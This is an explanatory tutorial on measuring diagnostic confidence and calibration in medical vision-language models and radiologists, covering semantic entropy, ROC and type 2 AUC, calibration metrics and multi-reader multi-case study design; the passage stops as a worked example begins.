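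This number can be far too high and still carry some information. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen answered "no" for all 864 chest X-rays in a test for pneumothorax, although half of them showed one. Its average confidence was 97.6%, but its accuracy was 50%. Ranking the images by the margin between "yes" and "no" still gave an AUC of 0.586, a little better than chance. Researchers can't always use this method because companies that sell the leading models often don't reveal the probabilities.

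Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked six models about 856 chest X-rays and added "State your confidence (0–100%)" to every question. One small open model, Qwen2-VL, stated 100% in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained errors. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 41 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 11 for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the gap may come from the questions, some of which asked for a description of everything on the X-ray. A single number can't show which of several findings the model is unsure about.

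The wording of the request also affects calibration, though not predictably. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,179 medical image questions. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, cut one model's average calibration error from 26% to 20% but raised another's from 28% to 40%. Warning the models that they would be "punished" for confident mistakes changed the average error by about three points or less, and increased it for three of the four models.

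A third method measures how often the model gives the same answer instead of using its stated confidence. Researchers ask the question perhaps 20 times in separate sessions, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) high enough for the answers to vary. If 16 of the 20 answers are "fracture", the rating for "fracture" is 80%.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, asked five models five times each whether wrist fractures extended into the joint. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 between its own answers, but was right only 52.4% of the time. Always giving whichever answer was correct more often would have scored 62%.

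Counting identical answers works for "yes" and "no" but not for free text, where "pneumothorax" and "air around the lung" would count as a disagreement. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used these steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 15 times at a high temperature.
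2. For each pair of answers, ask the model whether each one implies the other. If so, put them in the same group.
3. Work out the share of answers in each group, *p*.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* log₁₀ *p*. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and about 1.18 if all 15 differ.

If 12 answers mean "pneumothorax" and 3 mean "normal", the entropy is 0.22. If the 15 answers instead fall into three groups by meaning, with 9, 4 and 2 answers, it is 0.40.

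Wienholt and colleagues tested this on 706 radiology questions. GPT-4o answered 51.7% of them correctly. After they removed every question with an entropy above 0.3, it answered 76.3% of the remaining 334 correctly. Much of that gain came from discarding the hardest type of question. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions that asked what kind of scan the image was, but only 11 of the 125 that asked what was abnormal, and GPT-4o got 36.4% of those 11 right. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on the abnormality questions fell from 12.8% to 9.7% after filtering. The method helped to separate easy questions from hard ones, but it did little to show which diagnoses to trust. At least one wrong answer had an entropy of 0 because the model repeated it all 15 times.

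### Why repeating the question can miss an ambiguous image

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for such repeated mistakes. A vision-language model first converts the image into numbers, then writes its answer from those numbers and the question. Randomness enters only during the writing, so if the numbers strongly favor one interpretation, the model will repeat it no matter how often it is asked. In the paper's example, a model shown a misleading picture of a bag answers "pouch" every time.

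Their method instead adds a small amount of random noise to the image to make ten different copies, and the model answers the same question once about each. The method then groups the answers by meaning and picks a typical answer for each group. The uncertainty is the average difference in meaning between the typical answers, weighted by the size of the groups. Suppose seven answers are "nodule" and three are "nipple shadow", and a language model scores the distance between those meanings as 0.8. The uncertainty is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.34. If the three answers had been "small nodule", at a distance of 0.1, the uncertainty would be 0.04.

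Ta and colleagues keep the wording fixed because rewording the question tends to change the answers more than noise in the image does. If the wording varied, the result would mostly reflect the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

On a set of deliberately misleading pictures, the new score separated Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUC of 0.650, against 0.535 for ordinary semantic entropy. For Gemma 3, the improvement was negligible (0.665 against 0.660). On another set of misleading pictures, the new score outperformed semantic entropy by 0.08 to 0.10 for both models.

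These were everyday pictures and small open models, so the results may not carry over to radiology. The pictures were also misleading because they contradict what a model would expect from the question. A person looking carefully may have no trouble with them, whereas experts disagree about a contested X-ray even when they look carefully. Anyone using the method on medical images should first have a radiologist check that the noise doesn't hide a faint fracture.

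### A model that answered 90 almost every time

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest warning about stated confidence. The study used 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each saw one image at a time and had to say whether it showed a fracture, draw boxes around any fractures and give a confidence from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional image classifier on X-rays of other children from the same collection.

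The classifier reached an AUC of 0.905. The three language models classified between 49.5% and 54.6% of the patients correctly, which is roughly chance. Gemini gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude's ratings were nearly as uniform, with a median of 95 for "no" and 90 for "yes". After conversion to signed scores, the AUCs were 0.493 for GPT-4o, 0.488 for Claude and 0.518 for Gemini.

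GPT-4o had a different problem. It usually gave a high number with "yes" and a low number with "no", as if it were rating the chance of a fracture. The signed formula turns a "no" with a rating of 10 into 0.90, which counts as strong evidence for a fracture. This probably also explains why GPT-4o's average confidence was lower when it was right (56.1) than when it was wrong (65.4). About 56% of the images showed no fracture, so "no", with its low rating, was more often correct. Treating the ratings as the chance of a fracture would hardly have helped, because they mostly repeated the yes-or-no answers, which were no better than chance.

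A model that cannot detect the fractures has no basis for a rating, so this study provides little evidence about ratings on tasks a model can do. A model that is guessing should still give a rating of 50 rather than 90. The study also provides no evidence about contested cases, because Haupt and colleagues excluded every patient whose images were marked as diagnostically uncertain.

The three models date from the autumn of 2024, and newer ones are much better at finding fractures. Güler and colleagues tested models from March 2026 on 50 broken wrists. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the fracture in 99.6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.2%. Because every wrist was broken, a model that always answered "fracture" would have scored 100%.

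The ratings have improved less. In April 2026, Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 214 X-rays of broken hips (*Between Accessibility and Reliability*, 2026). Without any hints, the models found the fracture and named the correct side in about 80% of cases. When the models classified the type of fracture, GPT-5.4's median confidence was 93 for right answers and 91 for wrong ones, and Gemini's was 95 for both. Stated confidence was also nearly constant from case to case in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026).

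*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude and Gemini on blistering diseases of the mouth and found a more encouraging result. Claude's confidence was associated with whether its diagnosis was right, so a low rating could help pick out cases that need a second look. Its ratings were less convincing as probabilities because they differed from its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average, against 8 for Gemini. Claude did slightly better on another measure of calibration.

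### Stated confidence, agreement and a mixture of the two

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of rating on the same cases. The study used 94 five-option multiple-choice quizzes from a Korean ultrasound society and gave each quiz to four models 20 times.

Their hybrid rating, the Top Weighted Score, multiplies how often a model picks an option by the average confidence it states for that option. If a model picks A in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80, or 48. If it picks B in the other eight runs at 90%, B scores 36. The model's answer is then A, with a rating of 48.

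The table shows how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones, as an AUC where 0.5 is chance.

| Model (release date of the version tested) | First stated number | Average stated number | Share of runs that agree | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
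| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |

The hybrid ranked first for three of the four models, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Han and colleagues devised it after seeing the data, and with only 94 cases the margins of error are wide. For GPT-5, the hybrid's AUC range of 0.67 to 0.87 overlaps heavily with the first stated number's range of 0.61 to 0.83. The larger gap for Gemini is more convincing, since its first stated number was nearly useless while its agreement between runs was at least somewhat useful.

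The hybrid also reduced the calibration error, from 0.176 to 0.098 for GPT-5. Some of that improvement is automatic, because multiplying agreement by stated confidence lowers the ratings, which helps any overconfident model. For example, 80% agreement and 90% stated confidence give a rating of 72%. The same multiplication would make the ratings of an already well-calibrated model too low.

Han and colleagues found that about ten runs per case were enough to give stable results, but repeated runs are slow. One answer from GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average, and ten took about 16 minutes.

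### A pilot before the main study

A small trial would have revealed most of these failures. Thirty to fifty cases should be enough, provided that some are contested and none appears in the main study.

Researchers should plot a histogram of the ratings separately for "yes" and "no" answers. A spike at zero means that readers are skipping the normal cases, as in the bowel study. Low ratings for "no" answers suggest that the reader is rating how likely the condition is rather than confidence in the answer, as GPT-4o seems to have done. Researchers should also count the distinct values and the share of cases that received the most common one. If a model gives 90 to nearly every case, its ratings cannot be used to rank the cases, and researchers will need class probabilities or repeated answers instead.

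The next check is to run the same prompt about five times on each case and see whether the ratings vary more between cases than between repeats of one case. Gan-Or and colleagues did this with 25 hips. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, GPT-5.4's ratings scored 0.92 and Gemini's 0.15. Gemini's ratings averaged 97, so they differed little between cases, which lowers this score. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, which may explain part of the difference.

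The pilot is also the time to try two or three wordings and choose one. A small detail in the prompt can change the answers. Gemini identified the broken side with 97.7% accuracy when Gan-Or and colleagues named the correct hip in the prompt, but with only 57.0% accuracy when they named the wrong one. The prompt should therefore contain the same clinical information that the human readers get.

Before the main study, the researchers should write down the exact wording, the model version, the temperature, the number of repeats and the rule for missing or unreadable ratings. If they switch to whichever wording scores best on the main cases, the model will score higher on those cases than it would on new ones.

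## Turning ratings into ROC curves and measures of confidence

Once every case has a rating, researchers can check whether positive cases get higher ratings than negative ones, whether a reader is more confident when right than when wrong, and whether the stated percentages match the observed frequencies. A reader can do well on one and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

In an invented example, a radiologist rates 100 chest X-rays for an enlarged heart, from 1 (definitely absent) to 5 (definitely present), and answers "yes" at 4 or above. Half of the cases are positive. The example treats the reference standard as certain, although errors in it would change all the results.

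| Rating | Positive cases | Negative cases | True-positive rate if this rating and above count as "yes" | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3 | 20/50 = 0.40 | 3/50 = 0.06 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 | 34/50 = 0.68 | 8/50 = 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 42/50 = 0.84 | 16/50 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 47/50 = 0.94 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 50/50 = 1.00 | 50/50 = 1.00 |

### Drawing the curve and measuring the area

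The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. At the strictest threshold, only a 5 counts as "yes", which gives the point (0.06, 0.40). Lowering the threshold one step at a time adds (0.16, 0.68), (0.32, 0.84) and (0.60, 0.94). The curve starts at (0, 0), where nothing counts as "yes", and ends at (1, 1), where everything does. It flattens as it rises because each step adds more false alarms per enlarged heart detected. Moving the threshold from 4 to 3 adds eight detections and eight false alarms, while moving it from 3 to 2 adds only five detections and 14 false alarms.

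The simplest way to get the AUC is to join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the strips underneath. Each strip's area is its width times its average height. The strip between the first two points has an area of 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.054. Adding all five strips gives an AUC of 0.012 + 0.054 + 0.122 + 0.249 + 0.388 = 0.825.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 2,500 ways to pair a positive case with a negative one. The positive case has the higher rating in 1,900 pairs, and the two tie in 324. Counting each tie as half gives 2,062 out of 2,500, or 0.825.

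Nearly half of this area (0.388) lies to the right of the last point before the corner, where the radiologist would raise false alarms on more than 60% of healthy patients. No clinic would work that way, so sensitivity and specificity at the threshold readers actually use are worth reporting alongside the AUC.

Suppose an AI model gives the same yes-or-no answer as the radiologist on every case, but uses only two scores, 90 for "yes" and 10 for "no". Both are right on 76 of the 100 cases. The model's curve has a single point between the corners, (0.16, 0.68), and its AUC is 0.76. Because it uses only two scores, 944 of its pairs are ties. When readers use different numbers of ratings, comparing their AUCs is therefore partly a comparison of their rating scales.

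### Fitting a smooth curve

Straight lines between a few points usually cut off some of the area under the curve that a finer scale would reveal. The binormal model estimates the missing part. It assumes that each case gives the reader some amount of suspicion, and that these amounts form one bell curve for the positive cases and another for the negative ones. The ratings themselves don't have to be bell-shaped, as long as stretching or squeezing the scale could make them so. The ROC curve is then

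TPR = Φ(*a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(FPR))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The number *a* is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of the positive curve's standard deviation. The number *b* is the standard deviation of the negative curve divided by that of the positive one. The AUC is Φ(*a*/√(1 + *b*²)). For the radiologist, *a* is about 1.4 and *b* is 1, so the fitted AUC is about 0.84, slightly above the 0.825 from straight lines.

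The ROC model fails when the ratings contain too little information about the curve's shape. Many curves pass through the AI model's single point. Its AUC is 0.85 if *b* is 1 and 0.81 if *b* is 0.5. The data can't determine *b*, so the AUC depends on the value the analyst assumes. The bowel study had the same problem because so many of its ratings were zero.

A fitted curve can also have an implausible shape. When *b* is not 1, the curve dips below the diagonal near one corner, where a reader would do worse than by guessing. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, a threshold that flags 95% of the negative cases flags only 91% of the positive ones. The dip is often too small to matter, and some newer models rule it out. Researchers who fit a curve should still plot the original points over it and report the straight-line AUC. A large gap between the two AUCs means the fitted AUC depends mostly on the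 model's assumptions.

### When the reader must also mark a location

In an ordinary ROC analysis, a correct "yes" counts fully even if the reader gave it for the wrong reason. Suppose the radiologist is looking for lung nodules instead, with one nodule in each positive case, and 6 of the 34 correct "yes" answers point to a harmless shadow. Sensitivity is still 68%, but the radiologist has found only 28 of the 50 nodules, or 56%.

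In a free-response study, readers mark every suspicious spot and rate each mark. The researchers decide beforehand how close a mark must be to a nodule to count as a hit. The free-response ROC curve plots the share of nodules found against the average number of false marks per image. Here, the 6 misplaced marks and the 8 false alarms on healthy patients add up to 14 false marks on 100 images, or 0.14 per image.

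A reader can make any number of false marks, so the horizontal axis has no fixed upper limit and the area under the curve is no longer a probability. A common substitute is the chance that a real nodule gets a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark on a normal image. Unmarked nodules and unmarked normal images count as having the lowest possible rating.

### Is the reader more confident when right?

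The ordinary AUC measures how well ratings separate sick patients from healthy ones. The type 2 AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is more useful for deciding which answers need a second look. In the example, ratings of 1 and 5 count as high confidence, 2 and 4 as medium, and 3 as low.

| Radiologist's confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
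|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| Medium | 28 | 10 | 74% |
| Low | 8 | 8 | 50% |

There are 76 × 24, or 1,824, ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 944 pairs, and the two tie in 584. Counting each tie as half, the type 2 AUC is (944 + 292)/1,824, or about 0.68. The AI model gives every answer the same confidence, so all its pairs tie. Its type 2 AUC is therefore 0.50, the same as chance, and its confidence doesn't help find the 24 mistakes. Its ordinary AUC of 0.76 comes entirely from its yes-or-no answers.

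Confidence can also be informative for one answer and not for the other. *AI calls the bluff* tested a radiologist on 114 breast lesions, and the radiologist classified 74 (65%) correctly. When the radiologist called a lesion malignant, average confidence was 3.59 for right answers and 2.92 for wrong ones. For lesions called benign, it was 3.14 for right answers and 3.27 for wrong ones, so the radiologist was slightly more confident on average when missing a cancer than when correctly ruling one out. The difference is small and comes from one person, but a single type 2 AUC for all the answers would hide it. Researchers should therefore also calculate the measure separately for "yes" and "no" answers.

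### Why the type 2 AUC depends on accuracy, and what meta-d′ corrects

Easier cases raise the type 2 AUC even if the reader is no better at judging their own answers. In signal detection theory, this is true of an ideal reader, whose confidence reflects everything they saw. The theory's measure of skill is *d*′, the distance between the two bell curves when both have a standard deviation of 1. With a *d*′ of 1 and a threshold halfway between the curves, the ideal reader is right 69% of the time and has a type 2 AUC of 0.66. On easier cases, with a *d*′ of 2, the reader is right 84% of the time and the type 2 AUC is 0.80.

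The type 2 AUC also depends on the threshold. If the same reader sets the threshold for those easier cases high enough to miss half of the positive ones, the type 2 AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.75, even though the reader sees just as much in each image and judges it just as well.

Meta-*d*′ is meant to remove these effects. It is the *d*′ an ideal reader would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. Suppose a reader has a *d*′ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the two distributions, but a type 2 AUC of only 0.66. An ideal reader with a *d*′ of 1 would have the same type 2 AUC, so meta-*d*′ is roughly 1, and the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.5. In practice, software fits the whole pattern of ratings, not just the area. A ratio of 1 means the reader's confidence is as informative as the decisions allow, and a ratio of 0 means it carries no information about whether the decisions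 are correct.

The correction depends on the bell curves, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model's stated confidence to follow them. It also requires many mistakes, and a reader who is 95% accurate makes only five in 100 cases. If two readers have the same accuracy and threshold on the same cases, as the radiologist and the model do here, comparing their type 2 AUCs directly is simpler and safer.

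### Do the percentages mean what they say?

The measures so far use only the order of the ratings, but calibration depends on the numbers themselves. Suppose that, to test calibration, the radiologist replaces the ratings 1 to 5 with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. An overconfident colleague ranks the cases in the same order but gives 1%, 2%, 50%, 98% and 99%.

| Original rating | Actually positive | Radiologist says | Colleague says |
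|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 70% | 98% |
| 5 | 87% | 90% | 99% |

A calibration curve plots the stated percentage against the percentage of cases that are actually positive, and perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. The radiologist's points all lie within four percentage points of the diagonal, but only 74% of the cases the colleague rates at 98% are positive. Both readers have an AUC of 0.825 and a type 2 AUC of 0.68, because those measures don't depend on how far apart the stated percentages are.

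Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual percentages, with each group weighted by its number of cases. It is 2.8 percentage points for the radiologist and 14.8 for the colleague.

Calibration error is easy to misread. The AI model could bring its error to zero by giving its overall accuracy, 76%, as its confidence in every answer. When ratings run from 0 to 100, analysts have to group them into bins, and in a wide bin, overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others. In small bins, confidence and the observed rate can also differ by chance. Among 16 cases that each have a 50% chance of being positive, finding 6 to 10 positives, or 38% to 63%, would be unremarkable.

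The Brier score avoids the bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Lower is better, and a reader who always says 50% scores 0.25. The radiologist scores 0.167 and the colleague 0.195. In this example, both improve on 0.25 by 0.084 because they separate the cases equally well, but calibration errors then add 0.001 to the radiologist's score and 0.029 to the colleague's. Because the Brier score combines separation and calibration, it should not be used alone to measure calibration.

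The main advantage of the Brier score is that readers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a reader who believes there is a 60% chance of disease can expect 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.40 by saying 100%. Under a rule that added the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one, the same reader would do best by claiming to be certain.

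Some benchmarks use their own point systems. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 cases, with confidence rated from 0 to 4 and "I don't know" allowed. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. The score combines accuracy with confidence, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the models were less accurate or their confidence ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

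Poor calibration is often fixable. If the colleague's 98% reliably means 74%, researchers can use separate cases to work out the corrected numbers, then replace 98% with 74%. This keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

Changing how a model is trained can also improve calibration without much change in accuracy. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, trained two versions of a medical model on the same images. One wrote its answer as text, and the other assigned a probability to each listed option. On 200 classification cases, balanced accuracy (the average share of each class a model got right) was 0.65 for the text version and 0.69 for the probability version. Across the study's four kinds of task, assigning probabilities cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten, although the text version remained better at counting cells. The probability version also received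 more detailed feedback during training, so the output format may not explain the whole improvement.

### Overconfidence in people

Human readers misjudge their own accuracy too. Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion led a study of bone X-rays, published in *Radiology*. Gueta (2026) reported the results for the Israeli news site ynet in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"). After three practice images, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, decided whether each of 48 X-rays of varying difficulty showed a bone tumour or normal bone. On the hardest images, about 37% of the answers were right, while average confidence was about 80%.

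Guessing between "tumour" and "normal" would be right about half the time, so 37% accuracy suggests that the hardest images misled people, but it could also reflect how the researchers chose those images. If 100 X-rays all look equally normal but 20 hide a tumour, readers who say "normal, 80% sure" every time are right on 80 and perfectly calibrated. If researchers then classify the 20 that everyone got wrong as the hardest, accuracy on those is 0% and confidence is still 80%.

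Choosing hard images by the readers' own mistakes therefore makes even well-calibrated readers look overconfident. A fairer test defines difficulty in advance, for example by tumour size, or shows the calibration curve for all 48 images. The same applies when testing an AI model. The analysis used 2,806 decisions, about three-quarters of the 3,744 expected if all 78 people had read all 48 images, so missing answers may also have affected the result.

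Even so, readers with 80% confidence didn't recognise these images as difficult, and anyone who used that confidence to decide when to request a second opinion would have missed many of the errors. Bercovich told Gueta that the study points to a human limitation in decision-making rather than a lack of professionalism.

Other studies find smaller gaps. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, participants read ten melanoma cases and were right 62.8% of the time, while their average confidence was 69.2%. They were overconfident at every career stage, and medical students were the worst calibrated. *Measuring and teaching confidence calibration among radiologists* asked 60 radiologists and trainees to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a knee ligament was torn in each of 30 MRI images. Calibration improved with experience.

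Readers may also be overconfident with some words and underconfident with others. MIT Jameel Clinic's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* describes a study in which radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "very likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". The two errors could cancel out in an average over all their reports.

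In *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Arun, Park and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems a related but harder task. They showed the systems 257 bone X-rays, some normal and some with one of seven kinds of tumour, and asked for the most likely diagnosis and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

| System | Average confidence | Correct diagnosis | Average confidence when it reported no tumour | Tumours missed |
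|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray Interpreter GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 36.2% | 96.0% | 29.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 85.4% | 52.6% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| X-ray Interpreter Gemini | 88.6% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 6.6% |

Arun and colleagues describe ChatGPT as better calibrated than GPT-4.1, but its average confidence was 33 percentage points above its accuracy. All three systems were more confident when they reported no tumour than when they reported one, which is worrying for the two that missed about a quarter or more of the tumours. The averages don't show whether any of these systems is more likely to be wrong when it gives a lower rating. Measuring that would take a type 2 AUC. The images came from Radiopaedia, a public teaching collection, so the systems may have seen some of them during training, and their accuracy on new patients could be lower.

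## Designing and analysing a study with many readers and many cases

The measures described so far apply to one reader and one set of cases. The results would differ with other patients or other radiologists, so researchers also need to know how much they could vary. In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret many cases, and the analysis separates variation between readers from variation between cases.

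### Why 600 readings are worth far fewer

Most radiologists will miss a very faint nodule and find an obvious one, so they tend to be right or wrong on the same cases. One person's readings also resemble one another, because a cautious radiologist is cautious on every case. If six radiologists each read 100 cases, an analyst who treats the 600 readings as independent will report too small a margin of error.

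Suppose any two readers' results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Six readings of one case then carry as much information as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent readings, so the 600 readings are equivalent to about 171. Even with unlimited readers, each case would provide only as much information as two independent readings.

Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, divides the uncertainty in an average AUC into parts. In simplified form,

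variance = *C*/cases + *R*/readers + *I*/(cases × readers)

where *C* reflects how much cases differ in difficulty, *R* how much readers differ in skill, and *I* how much particular readers struggle with particular cases. The full version has seven terms because it treats positive and negative cases separately. Adding readers does nothing to the first term, and adding cases does nothing to the second.

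### Who reads which cases, and when

In a fully crossed study, 20 radiologists might all read the same 100 cases. In a split-plot study, they could form four groups of five, with each group reading its own 100 cases. Each radiologist still reads 100 cases, but the study covers 400. Estimates are usually more precise because fewer readings are of the same case, but researchers need a reference standard for four times as many cases.

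Gallas gives the example of VIPER, an FDA study of digital and film mammography with 20 readers in four groups. The standard error of the AUC was 0.023 in a split-plot design with 80 cancers and 0.041 in a fully crossed design in which every reader read the same 30 cancers. Much of the reduction in error presumably came from the extra cancers.

Sometimes different people have to read under each condition. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, four readers interpreted two kinds of mammogram, and another four interpreted the MRI scans. This makes it harder to tell whether a difference in performance comes from the scans or the readers. Separate groups can also require more readers. A planning example in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) needed eight readers and 134 cases when everyone read under both conditions,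 but 20 readers and 135 cases with separate groups.

Readers who see a case twice may remember it, so the FDA recommends a random reading order and at least four weeks between sessions (the washout period). In a crossover design, each radiologist reads half the cases with the software and half without it in the first session, then swaps the halves in the second. Any tiredness or practice then affects both conditions equally.

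In a sequential design, the radiologist gives an answer, sees the software's output and immediately answers again. This removes the wait between the two answers, but a radiologist who expects help may put less effort into the first one. The FDA suggests withholding the software's output on a random share of cases and revealing which ones only after the first answer.

A language model needs no washout period if each case starts a new session. If researchers put many cases into one conversation, the earlier images and answers can influence later answers.

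### How many readers and cases

Hillis and Schartz based their planning example on a study in which five radiologists read two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear in the aorta. The table shows what a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05.

| Readers | Cases | Total readings under two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
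| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

With five or more readers, the total amount of reading is nearly constant, so the best combination of readers and cases depends on whether radiologists or cases are harder to find. Three readers are too few to show how much radiologists differ, and adding cases hardly makes up for that. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more. Gallas's rule of thumb is at least three readers per case, and at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases per reader.

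These minimums also apply to any subgroup that researchers want to report separately. If experts disagree on 10% of cases, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 such cases, too few for a separate AUC.

Researchers should design a study to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If they design it around the difference found in a pilot study, and that difference is large, the study may miss a smaller one that still matters to patients.

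### Adding positive or difficult cases

Besides adding positive cases, researchers may add difficult ones, because easy cases don't separate good readers from average ones. Both are forms of enrichment, which affects each measure differently.

| Measure | More positive cases | More difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | Unchanged if readers keep the same threshold | Usually fall |
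| AUC | Little change | Usually falls |
| Type 2 AUC (whether confidence is higher for right answers) | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Calibration | Probabilities that suit the clinic become too low | Overconfidence often becomes more visible |

People may lower their threshold for reporting a disease when it is more common among the cases they read. VIPER's readers interpreted sets in which 11%, 29% or 50% of the women had cancer. The ROC curves were nearly identical, but both sensitivity and the false-positive rate rose as cancer became more common. A model given each case in a new session has no information about how common the disease is in the set unless the prompt reveals it. In an enriched study, radiologists may therefore report cancer more readily while the model does not, which makes it misleading to compare only their sensitivities.

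The effect on calibration can be large. Suppose 10% of patients in a clinic have a disease, and researchers raise the share to 50% in their study. Positive cases become nine times as common relative to negative ones. If a model is well calibrated in the clinic, 20% of the cases it rates at 20% have the disease there. In the study, the share rises to nine in 13, or 69%, so the model appears badly underconfident. Counting each negative case nine times in the analysis corrects this if the added positive cases resemble those in the clinic.

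Adding difficult cases can raise the type 2 AUC if the reader recognises that they are difficult, but lowers it otherwise. For example, a model that is right on 95 of 100 easy cases and equally confident in every answer has a type 2 AUC of 0.50. If the researchers add 100 difficult cases, and the model gets 60 right and gives all 100 a lower confidence rating, its type 2 AUC rises to 0.75.

Weighting can also correct for oversampling contested cases. From an archive of 1,000 cases, researchers might take all 100 contested ones and a random 100 of the other 900. A model that is right on 60% of the contested cases and 95% of the others has a raw accuracy of 77.5% on this sample. Counting each uncontested case nine times gives an estimate of 91.5% for the whole archive.

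The FDA accepts cases that are difficult for clinicians but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. Selecting cases a model is known to have gotten wrong would exaggerate its overconfidence, as it would with human readers.

### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The most widely used analyses of MRMC studies rest on a model that the statisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published in 1995. It splits each reader's AUC into five parts:

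AUC = mean + condition + reader + interaction + error

The condition might be reading with or without software. The reader term accounts for differences in skill between radiologists, and the interaction accounts for differences in how much they gain from the software. The error term covers chance variation in which cases the study included and inconsistency in each reader's own ratings.

The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. If the researchers repeated the study with an easier set, most of the AUCs would rise together. Three covariances measure how strongly two AUCs move together from one set of cases to another:

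- Cov1 is for one reader under two conditions.
- Cov2 is for two readers under the same condition.
- Cov3 is for two readers under different conditions.

Researchers can estimate the covariances with the jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time and recalculates every AUC. Cov2 is normally at least as large as Cov3, because two readers have more in common when they work under the same condition. The difference matters because it reflects chance effects that favour one condition for all the readers, and averaging over readers does not remove these effects.

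For *J* readers and two conditions, the test compares the average gain with the variation expected by chance:

*F* = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + *J*(Cov2 − Cov3)]

MS(T) is *J*/2 times the square of the average gain. MS(TR) is half the variance of the readers' individual gains. If the estimated Cov2 is less than the estimated Cov3, the analyst sets their difference to zero.

The result also depends on the degrees of freedom, which represent how much information the study has about chance variation. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used *J* − 1 for two conditions, which made the test too cautious. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* describes 2,000 simulated studies with no true difference between the conditions. A sound test would have wrongly reported a difference in about 100 of them, but the original one never did. Stephen Hillis corrected this with a new formula, which for two conditions is

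df = (*J* − 1) × {[MS(TR) + *J*(Cov2 − Cov3)] / MS(TR)}²

### A worked example

Five radiologists read the same cases without and with an AI system.

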